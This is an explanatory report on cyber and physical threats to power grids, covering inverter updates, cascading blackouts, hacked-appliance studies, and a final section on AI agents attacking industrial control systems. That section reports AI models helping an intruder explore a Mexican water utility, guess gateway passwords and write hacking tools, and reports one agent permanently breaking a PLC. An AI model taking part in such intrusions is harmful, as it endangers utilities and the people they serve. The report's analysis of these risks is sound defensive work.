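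The effect of such an attack on the grid is less certain. The grid easily survived the 2.66 GW loss in 2023, when its frequency fell only from the normal 50 hertz to about 49.88. DNV's simulations suggested that voltage might be a greater danger. If many inverters suddenly changed the support they give to local voltage, protective devices could disconnect other generators nearby. DNV kept the detailed results out of the public version, so outsiders cannot check how likely that is.

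The grid loses all its solar power every evening without failing, because operators know when the sun will set and other power stations gradually take over. A sudden loss at noon could cause a blackout, but the missing solar power alone would not keep the lights off for weeks if those power stations still worked. Repairs could take much longer than restoring power, however. If malware ruined 5 million rooftop inverters and 20,000 technicians each replaced four a day, the work would take about two months, assuming manufacturers could supply the replacements.

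### Whether the threat is real, and what the new rules change

The evidence that manufacturers could switch off inverters is much stronger than the evidence that any of them intends to. The European Commission has based its case against Chinese inverters partly on classified information, and *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) reports that an official named blackouts as a worst case. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels rejected the claim. Press reports in 2025 described hidden communication devices in Chinese inverters, but *The hidden digital highways threatening critical solar PV infrastructure* (Geyer, 2025) notes that few details supported them. DNV has found no direct evidence of a deliberate back door in the inverters it has tested, though it often finds extra connections that the manufacturer has not clearly documented.

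A manufacturer hardly needs a hidden device to cause damage if its customers already accept its updates. An outside hacker could also attack through those updates, and a German or Austrian manufacturer would be as useful to them as a Chinese one. Rules based on the country of manufacture mainly address the risk that a government orders its own companies to cause damage. DNV rates this scenario as very unlikely, because the victim could treat it as an act of war, but also as the one with the greatest impact.

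In April 2026 the Commission began barring EU money from projects that use inverters from countries it considers high-risk. Analysts quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) estimate that Chinese suppliers provide more than 80% of Europe's solar inverters and that the ban will affect about 20% of projects, mostly large solar farms. *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026) estimates that it will affect about 14% of the solar capacity Europe is likely to install by 2030. If Europe adds 60 GW a year, that is about 8 GW, compared with the 337 GW it already had in 2024. The ban does not cover existing equipment, and manufacturers have the least direct access to the large farms it mostly affects.

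Cost explains part of this. *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, an IEA commentary by Levi, Paoli and colleagues, estimates that choosing an inverter from a country outside the high-risk group adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar farm and around 20% to the cost of a small system whose inverter also manages a battery.

American rules also leave existing equipment alone. On 28 July 2026 the telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, which stops new models from getting approval. In August it narrowed the rule to grid-connected inverters, according to Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*. Models that already had approval can stay on sale, and they can receive software updates until at least January 2029. These updates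 can repair known flaws, but they use the channel that worries the government.

Lithuania instead bans remote control of solar and wind plants above 100 kilowatts by manufacturers from high-risk countries, and since May 2026 the law has covered existing plants too. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters, but another company has to carry out remote maintenance and updates. This seems to suit the problem better than a funding ban, provided that one maintenance company does not end up controlling most of the country's plants. The law leaves out small inverters on houses, which manufacturers can reach most easily.

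Sending updates in stages would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, and the company adopted staged releases after the crash. If a manufacturer with 80 GW of inverters sent each update to 1% of them first, a faulty one would disable at most 0.8 GW before anyone noticed. Staged releases are much less useful against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can write software that behaves normally until a chosen date, after every inverter has received it.

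Limiting how quickly an inverter can change its output would reduce the harm from both accidents and attacks. DNV rates a gradual loss of 3 to 10 GW as minor and a sudden loss of the same size as more serious, because operators and automatic controls have time to respond to a gradual loss. If each inverter took half an hour to shut down, the grid would lose 8 GW at about 270 MW a minute. The limit would have to be in a part of the inverter that software updates cannot change.

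## Large blackouts and simulated attacks: how failures spread through a connected grid

High-voltage lines join Europe's national grids, so the connected countries can share a reserve of about 3 GW for sudden losses. When two French nuclear plants stopped in 2023, removing 2.66 GW, power stations across the continent made up the difference. In April 2025 Spain lost slightly less, about 2.5 GW, but within half a minute almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. The connections that let regions help one another can also spread a failure, so an attacker may cause a far larger blackout than the loss of the equipment they control would cause by itself.

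### How a cascade spreads

Electricity divides among all the lines between generators and customers. Operators can't direct it with valves, as one can with water, so when one line switches off, its power immediately shifts to the others.

Suppose four identical lines bring 3,200 MW to a city, 800 MW on each, and each can carry 1,100 MW. This grid meets the N-1 rule because if one line fails, the other three carry 1,067 MW each, which is within their limit. If a second line fails before operators have adjusted, the last two must carry 1,600 MW each, 45% above their limit. The overloaded lines heat up, stretch and sag, perhaps far enough to touch a tree. Both soon switch off and the whole city loses power, although only two of the four lines failed on their own.

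Protective relays can speed up the spread of failures. A common type divides the voltage on its line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay disconnects the line. But if heavy demand doubles the current and pulls the voltage down by 10%, the ratio also falls, to 0.9 ÷ 2 = 45% of its usual value. The relay may then disconnect a line that has no fault, which shifts its load onto other lines.

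If the lost lines were bringing power from elsewhere, the area now has more demand than generation. Its generators slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × H),

where the shortfall is a fraction of the running generators' capacity and H is the number of seconds for which their spinning parts could supply full power from their own motion. With a 10% shortfall and an H of 4 seconds, a 60-hertz grid loses 0.75 hertz every second. Voltage can also leave its limits, in either direction. Generators have relays of their own that disconnect them when frequency or voltage becomes dangerous, and each one that goes makes the shortfall worse.

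### Load shedding, islands and black start

Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In the city with four lines, cutting off 1,000 MW after the second failure would leave 1,100 MW on each remaining line, so about a third of customers would lose power instead of all of them. Load shedding has to be automatic because people are too slow. In the 10% example, the frequency takes less than a second to fall to 59.3 hertz, where load shedding typically starts in North America.

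According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), each North American region had to be able to shed at least 25–30% of its demand this way, in steps. The last step came just above the roughly 57.5 hertz at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

A grid can also split into electrical islands when relays cut the lines between regions. Each island then has to match its own generation to its own demand. An island that has enough power stations, or sheds enough load, keeps its power on and no longer depends on the failing region.

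If an island goes dark, operators must restart it without outside power, which is called a black start. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines, can start alone. Operators use one of these to power a line to a bigger station, start that station, and then reconnect customers a block at a time. The early steps are delicate because connecting a 50 MW neighbourhood to an island generating 500 MW raises demand by 10%, compared with 0.2% on a 25,000 MW grid. Once several islands are steady, operators match their timing and join them.

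### North America, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the control-room computers of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, began to fail, and its operators lost their alarms. Starting at 15:05, three of its major lines failed after sagging into trees the company had not cut back. Over the next hour the power moved to smaller lines, which failed in turn. Nobody realised how serious this was. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis-Star, which was overloaded but had no short circuit.

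After that, operators could not stop the failures from spreading. Power that had been flowing north through Ohio shifted to a route around the other side of Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Relays on those lines responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit. By 16:13, seven minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

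The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, at most a tenth of GovAI's threshold for a catastrophe. If the average person was without power for one day, the outage totaled 1.2 billion person-hours, about 350 times the highest estimate for the Ukrainian blackouts of December 2015.

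The Task Force thought that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed might have prevented the cascade. That is 2.4% of the load the region eventually lost. The area had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, and the rules did not require one.

The existing load shedding acted late and only in some areas. It disconnected about 25,600 MW, most of it in New York and Ontario, but much of both still lost power. This was partly because frequency and voltage were swinging too violently to settle, and partly because many generators had relays set to disconnect them too soon, some in conditions that posed no real danger to them. About 84% of the lost generators tripped after the region had broken into islands, when their power was most needed.

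Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power as one island, and about half of western New York's demand stayed on in another. To the south and west, the cascade died out because the disturbance weakened with distance and the denser high-voltage networks there had enough lines to absorb it. About 90% of demand on the grid that covers eastern North America was never affected. Spare lines limited the blackout, but only after it had reached 50 million people.

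An intruder might have been able to cause the 2003 blackout by disabling the control room's alarms and opening the breakers on three lines. Hackers have done similar things in Ukraine, but no cascade followed. Whether one does depends mostly on how heavily loaded the neighbouring lines already are. Unlike the trees that caused FirstEnergy's lines to fail, an attacker could choose the timing, but would have to know the grid's condition better than FirstEnergy's own operators did.

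### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with too much voltage. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe and the continent's most severe in over 20 years, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to a combination of causes.

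Long power lines raise the voltage when they carry little power, and something has to absorb reactive power to bring it back down. The several methods Spain had for doing this all fell short that day. Solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but only manually. At 12:32 they had 58% of the capacity connected and no time to add the rest.

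Earlier that day, power flows on the grid had been oscillating. French and Spanish operators followed the agreed procedure and calmed the oscillations by switching on more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. These steps also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. That range was unusually wide in Spain, where 400-kilovolt lines could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left generators little margin before their overvoltage protection disconnected them.

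The rest took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of solar and wind power disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

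Each loss also removed some of the equipment absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more generators. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the investigators' first findings, gives the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts when it tripped. That was within even Portugal's stricter limit, so at least this first loss had more to do with local equipment and settings than with an extreme voltage on the main grid.

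Automatic load shedding started in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because it is designed for a grid with too little generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A defence against one kind of failure can therefore be useless against another. Europe's 3 GW reserve did not help either, although the generation Spain lost at first was well within it. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the investigators made 23 recommendations, most of which grid operators can carry out themselves.

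The Iberian outage cut off all electricity demand in both Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to the trade publication Digital Substation. More than 50 million people lost power for about ten hours, according to *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly 500 million person-hours. France had only a brief disturbance near the border, because the cross-border lines disconnected before the collapse could spread.

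### Restarting a grid that still works

Portugal's grid was fully restored after 12 hours and Spain's after 16, according to The Portugal News (2026). Spain began its recovery with power from France and Morocco, through the same connections that had disconnected a few hours earlier, and added black starts at some of its own plants. Portugal started from two black-start plants and later got help from Spain. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, although some first attempts had failed and some lines kept tripping.

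The recovery was this quick because the generators and transformers were mostly undamaged. The relays that spread a cascade do so by disconnecting equipment before heat or vibration destroys it. The Task Force wrote of the 2003 blackout that a generator that disconnects early is in good condition to help rebuild the grid. Operators can then restore power without replacing transformers, though restarting machines and closing breakers in the right order takes hours or days.

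Restarting a grid can be slow even when its equipment still works. The American and Canadian blackout shut down 19 nuclear units, and nuclear plants can take days to return to full power after a sudden shutdown. This is probably part of why Ontario had to ration electricity for more than a week. Black-start plants can also fail to start, as some did in Spain, and operators seldom practise on a grid that has actually lost power.

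For an attacker using only software, starting a cascade and doing lasting physical damage are largely separate tasks. To destroy transformers, the attacker has to get past the protective relays, as hackers tried to do in the 2016 attack near Kyiv. If the relays work, operators can end even a national blackout, unless the attacker can keep interfering with the restart.

### Deaths in a blackout

A disruption can still kill people. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number expected from records for 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, for a total of about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28%. Most of the excess deaths were from disease, because accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths.

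People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, lists the researchers' suggested explanations. Lifts and subways had stopped, so people had to climb stairs and walk in the August heat. Ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies were closed.

The evidence from Spain is weaker. Officials counted eight deaths from the 2025 blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four involved fires or fumes from makeshift light, heat or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain, mostly among women over 84, over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, the Spanish increase was no longer clear, possibly because some very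 frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García and colleagues estimated 147 excess deaths with a different model, but their range included zero, and they found similar increases on ordinary days in earlier years.

The two blackouts had similar estimated death rates. Assuming eight million New Yorkers lost power for about a day, the city had one excess death for every 2.1 million person-hours without power. Assuming 45 million people in mainland Spain lost it for ten hours, Spain had one for every 2.7 million, though uncertainty in the Spanish estimate gives a range of 1.5 million to 16 million. At these rates, the 2015 attack in Ukraine would have caused one or two deaths, far too few for a statistical study to detect. The rate would probably rise in a longer blackout, as hospital generators ran short of fuel and homes grew too hot or too cold.

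### Hacked air conditioners

Utilities guard power stations and substations, but a homeowner's air conditioner may be on the internet with a weak password. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated what would happen if an attacker took over many such appliances and switched them on together, without touching the grid's own controls.

"BlackIoT: IoT Botnet of High Wattage Devices Can Disrupt the Power Grid" simulated attacks that use hacked appliances to change electricity demand suddenly. In a small standard model of the western American grid, with nine connection points, a 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. An attacker would need an estimated 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause that rise. In a detailed model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise, equivalent to about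 210,000 air conditioners, set off a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. A sudden change in demand could also disrupt a black start (restarting the grid after a blackout), when the grid is small and easily disturbed.

The number of appliances in the first result reflects the small size of the nine-point model, which has a total demand of 315 MW, about as much as a medium-sized city. Thirty percent of that is less than 100 MW. The real western grid has a peak demand of around 160,000 MW, so the same percentage there would take 48 million air conditioners at one kilowatt each.

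The Polish result is more worrying because it is based on a national grid, but it is also harder to believe. Demand on any grid rises by more than 1% on an ordinary morning, although more slowly than in the simulated attack. Many single generators produce more than 210 MW, and under the N-1 rule a grid should be able to lose any one of them. A cascade from such a small change suggests that some lines in the model were already at their limits.

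Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) by simulating the same kind of attack, and some stronger ones, on a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The main change was that they modelled how protections, including relays and automatic load shedding, respond as a cascade develops. Some attacks split the grid into parts, and some made the protections cut off customers in a controlled way, but the grid withstood a large variety of attacks and avoided a complete blackout.

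Load shedding makes such a difference because, if hacked appliances are spread evenly, disconnecting a neighbourhood also disconnects its hacked appliances. When demand rises by a fraction a, the grid has to shed a ÷ (1 + a) of the new total to return to the original demand.

| Sudden rise in demand | Share of customers to disconnect | One-kilowatt appliances needed on a 100,000 MW grid |
|---|---|---|
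| 1% | 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 9% | 10 million |
| 30% | 23% | 30 million |
| 50% | 33% | 50 million |

The automatic schemes the Task Force described could shed 25–30% of load, so even a 30% rise is roughly within their reach. The calculation leaves out spare generation, which would help the grid, and overloaded lines and violent swings, which would hurt it. In 2003, such swings helped cause load shedding to fail, though it looked adequate on paper. Even a successful defence might leave nearly a quarter of customers without power for a while, which would itself be a large blackout.

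Other studies also found that the number of appliances matters a great deal. *IoT-enabled Distributed Cyber-attacks on Transmission and Distribution Grids* (2017) simulated an attacker using the best possible strategy, but with few internet-controlled appliances the attack had no effect on the local grid. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) describes an earlier study that looked for the same effect on the frequency of Europe's grid from computers and printers, which each use much less power.

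Later work has focused on conditions that would make the attack easier. Lakshminarayana, Ospina and Konstantinou (2022) studied the low demand of the pandemic lockdowns, when wind and solar farms supplied more of the power. These farms have little or no spinning mass directly connected to the grid, so H is smaller. If H falls from 4 seconds to 2, the frequency drops twice as fast and the protections have half as long to act. Because the study again used the nine-point model, its result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) uses a 36-zone model of Britain built on open data, which is closer to a real national grid.

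Appliances are also drawing more power. A home charger for an electric car typically draws about seven kilowatts, so 430,000 of them switched on together would add 3 GW of demand, as much as Europe's reserve. It would take three million air conditioners to do the same. Few attackers could take over that many chargers house by house, but a company that manages chargers through one cloud service might already control that many, as inverter manufacturers do with rooftop solar panels. Connection to the larger grid still helps, because an attacker who wants to upset Portugal's frequency has to overcome a reserve shared by the whole continent, at least until the lines to France disconnect.

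Huang and colleagues showed that protections can handle many sudden changes in demand, but during the Iberian blackout, load shedding made little difference in Spain because the problem was high voltage. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings there did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A model that leaves out local voltage equipment, or assumes every generator follows the rules, would probably have missed such a collapse.

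### Nine substations

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American high-voltage grid. According to the newspaper, the analysis found that saboteurs could black out the country from coast to coast by knocking out nine of its 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day. The nine would come from a group of about 30 important substations. The analysis dealt with physical sabotage and followed a 2013 attack in which gunmen damaged transformers at a California substation.

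The idea that losing nine substations could black out the mainland United States isn't absurd, even though nine is less than 0.02% of the total. Three line failures and other problems within about an hour were enough to start the 2003 cascade, and losing nine substations at once is far more than the N-1 rule covers. But the mainland has three separate grids, in the east, the west and Texas, with only small links between them, so attackers would need to start a cascade in each. The 2003 cascade stopped after cutting off about a tenth of the eastern grid's demand.

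The regulator never released the analysis, so nobody outside the government can check how it treated load shedding, islands or the operators' response. The regulator's acting head at the time, Cheryl LaFleur, criticised the newspaper for publishing sensitive information. The claim is best read as a worst case, in which attackers choose the most damaging targets on the hottest day.

The newspaper also reported that the blackout could last weeks or months. An outage that long depends on the attackers destroying large transformers. An attacker who used only software to open the breakers at the same nine substations might cause a similar cascade, but the transformers would still work, and operators could start restoring power the same day. The attacker would also have to know which nine substations to choose, break into the systems of several different owners, and act on all of them within minutes.

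### Maps of a grid and models of its power

Finding the few substations that matter takes a model, and researchers disagree about how simple it can be. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential abstract model in *Nature* of two networks, which could represent a power grid and the communication system that controls it. A point in either network worked only if its partner in the other network worked and it was still connected to the main part of its own. The team removed some points at random and followed the failures back and forth between the networks until no more points failed.

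If p is the fraction of points that survive the initial removal and k is the average number of links per point, the fraction P still working at the end satisfies, for two randomly linked networks,

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

The term is squared because a point needs a connection in both networks. A single random network falls apart when p drops below 1 ÷ k, and the linked pair when p drops below about 2.46 ÷ k. With four links per point, a single network can lose 75% of its points before it breaks up completely, but the pair can lose only 39%. The pair also collapses suddenly, while the single network shrinks gradually.

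Buldyrev and colleagues used the Italian blackout of September 2003 as their example because failures in the grid and its communications made each other worse. Their model assumes that a point in one network fails as soon as its partner in the other does. The mathematics is sound, but that assumption is much too strong for a power grid. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after attackers had ruined their communications, and Ukrainian crews ran substations by hand.

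The abstract model also leaves out the physics of electricity. Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack (2010) tested how much that matters. They removed parts of 40 areas of the eastern American grid and of a standard test grid, either at random or deliberately, and measured the harm in three ways. Two measures used only the map of connections, and tracked how long the routes between points became and how many generators each customer area could still reach. The third used a model of cascading power flows to calculate how much demand lost its supply.

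Deliberate attacks did more harm than random failures on all three measures, so the map of connections contains some information. But which attack looked worst depended on the measure, and in individual simulations the map-based measures correlated only weakly with blackout size. Hines and colleagues concluded that relying on the map alone can be misleading. In the 2003 cascade, for example, when Ohio's lines failed, the surge went around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, along lines that a map of Ohio would not include.

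An attacker can find maps of the transmission network much more easily than its current flows, limits and relay settings, so attacking a target chosen from a map might do no harm on the day. Defenders who rely on maps could likewise spend money protecting the wrong substations.

In a 2017 study, Hines, Mert Korkali and others replaced the abstract rules with more realistic ones, in which operators can also use the communication system to see a cascade developing and reduce demand to stop it. In all but the most extreme version, a closer link between the grid and the communication system made blackouts smaller, the opposite of what the abstract model predicts. This benefit depends on the communication system carrying genuine measurements and commands. An intruder who controls it can use the link to hide the cascade from operators or open more breakers.

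## AI agents against industrial control systems

An attacker using only software would probably have to break into several companies and act in all of them within minutes to black out a whole region. That takes many skilled people, which few groups have. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, could do much of their work, and an attacker can run many copies at once. Agents have already completed a simulated attack on an industrial network and helped an intruder explore a real water utility. They could make infrastructure much less safe if it has been safe mainly because attackers lacked skilled labour, but they matter less if the main reason was spare capacity and physical protection.

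### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can get through them without help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

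In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the American company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the office computers, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

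Both networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the model access to them at the start. A real utility might have security software that notices an intruder, as the larger Polish heat plant did, but in these tests the model could set off any number of alerts without consequence. AISI plans harder tests with active defences.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the model's success rate on Cooling Tower precisely. Three successes in ten would not be surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An attacker could keep trying, and at a 30% success rate, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a defended network, though, each failed attempt could alert the staff.

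An attempt by an AI agent costs little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with two older Anthropic models and between $1.19 and $46 with two cheaper ones. None of the four models finished the network, so these are the costs of failed attempts. If a model that succeeds 30% of the time cost $850 an attempt, each success would cost about $2,800, about the same as 20 hours of an expert's time at $140 an hour. On those figures, an agent saves little money on a single target. The advantage is that an attacker can start a hundred agents the same day but can seldom find that many experts.

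Newer models do better, and by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on tests of the next model, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at a different set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved 86 of 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, but it solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's examples are a database, a browser and a phone, so the results are better evidence about office networks than about the industrial controllers behind them.

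In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested that spring exceeded that trend. In July it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading ones. If that gap held, a downloadable model as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, although AISI warned that open models might not match so large a jump on the same schedule. A few months is very little time for a utility whose controllers stay in service for ten years or more.

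### An industrial gateway in Monterrey

An attacker using AI models has already broken into the network of a real water utility, which serves the whole metropolitan area of Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to study those concerning the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them programs that the models had written.

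The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been looking for industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude came across an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between the plant's equipment and the office and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. It identified the server as a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the operational technology.

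Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. Someone with no industrial background might have mistaken the gateway for an ordinary office server and ignored it. But Claude still needed the password, and the attempt failed without it, as did the one on the Polish display computers, where the attackers could not guess the administrator password.

Dragos concluded that the models had sped up well-known techniques but added no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. Claude wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line set of hacking tools, and Dragos thought such work now took hours instead of days or weeks. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argues that utilities need this monitoring too. The advice is sensible, though a good password was enough protection in this case.

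After a correct guess, the outcome would have depended on whatever protection lay behind the gateway. More than five million people live in the Monterrey area, about as many as in 3,000 towns the size of Braham, the Minnesota town whose water tower kept it supplied while its plant was stopped. If an intruder had cut off water to the whole area for one hour, the loss would have been about five million person-hours, more than the highest estimate for the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Stored water and manual operation would probably have delayed or prevented that, but a utility of this size needs them far more than a small town does.

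### A model water plant and a broken controller

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to reproduce attacks on a model water treatment plant. Their purpose was defensive, because a team that can replay an attack can check whether a new safeguard stops it. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, that is about 40 times faster.

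An outsider would probably gain less than that, because the laboratory's researchers had built tools for Claude in advance and were working on their own model plant. But the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now far behind the best models. When one of the researchers' tools failed, Claude noticed and found another known way to do the same job.

In September 2026, the security firm Forescout reported a less successful experiment. Its researchers had already written a program that could take control of one model of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Claude succeeded only after a researcher corrected its false leads and supplied analysis it could not do alone. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74. Forescout conceded that the researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

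The researchers then asked Claude to extend the program, and one of its attempts permanently broke the PLC. An attacker who wanted to control the equipment would count this as a failure, but it is also physical damage, because the owner has to replace the device. An error-prone agent attacking a hundred sites could therefore cause more lasting damage than its user intended, especially where the manufacturer no longer makes the controller. Staff are also likely to notice a PLC that keeps crashing.

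Most of the effort in the Forescout experiment went into understanding the new controller model. Once Claude had done that, it produced two working variations within 12 minutes. Forescout expects that better AI models could make it much easier to move from one related design to the next, which would weaken the protection that comes from using a mix of similar controllers.

### The alerts of late 2026

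American agencies first warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI against real controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes unidentified attackers who used AI to write programs that could read and change data in programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The agencies thought the attackers were studying sites and developing tools to disrupt operations later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

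*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a firm that tests industrial security: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He added that an attack takes little effort to finish after this kind of preparation. That is probably true of disruption, since locking operators out of a PLC takes little knowledge of the plant. The claim is less convincing for physical damage, because an attacker still has to learn which part of a particular plant has no mechanical protection.

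On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model run much of an intrusion. Attackers had used it since at least August, and energy was among the sectors they targeted. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said that some attackers had gained high-level access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical skill could attack many targets at once. The article also reports a CrowdStrike finding that one Chinese group had used the program to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

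One of those intrusions went through a shared supplier, a cloud backup service. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 of the service's customers, while The Vanguard USA describes actual access to them. In either case, the supplier gave the attackers a route to more organisations than they could have studied separately.

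On 30 November CISA said, without giving a total, that it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI agents, some at critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency found the tools increased attackers' speed and the number of organisations they targeted, but did not change their techniques or the weaknesses they looked for. On 5 December the FBI said that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the hackers had probed systems and stolen data with limited human involvement.

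None of these warnings describes a physical effect, such as a power cut or a stopped pump. The agencies may not have published everything, and staff can mistake an attack for a contractor's error, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant. Still, a large outage would be hard to hide. The most likely explanation is that most of these attackers wanted data or access to sell or use later. Their campaigns are therefore good evidence that AI increases the number of break-ins, but they have not yet tested the equipment that limits the harm.

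### The cost of attacking many sites

In the cost model, AI can reduce both the effort per design and the effort per site. Suppose 100 sites use ten designs between them, and each design again needs 1,000 hours of work and each site 500. The table shows the human hours needed if AI makes some of the work ten times faster.

| What AI speeds up tenfold | Hours on designs | Hours on sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
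| nothing | 10,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| work on designs only | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| work on sites only | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| both | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| both, except 100 hours at each site | 1,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |

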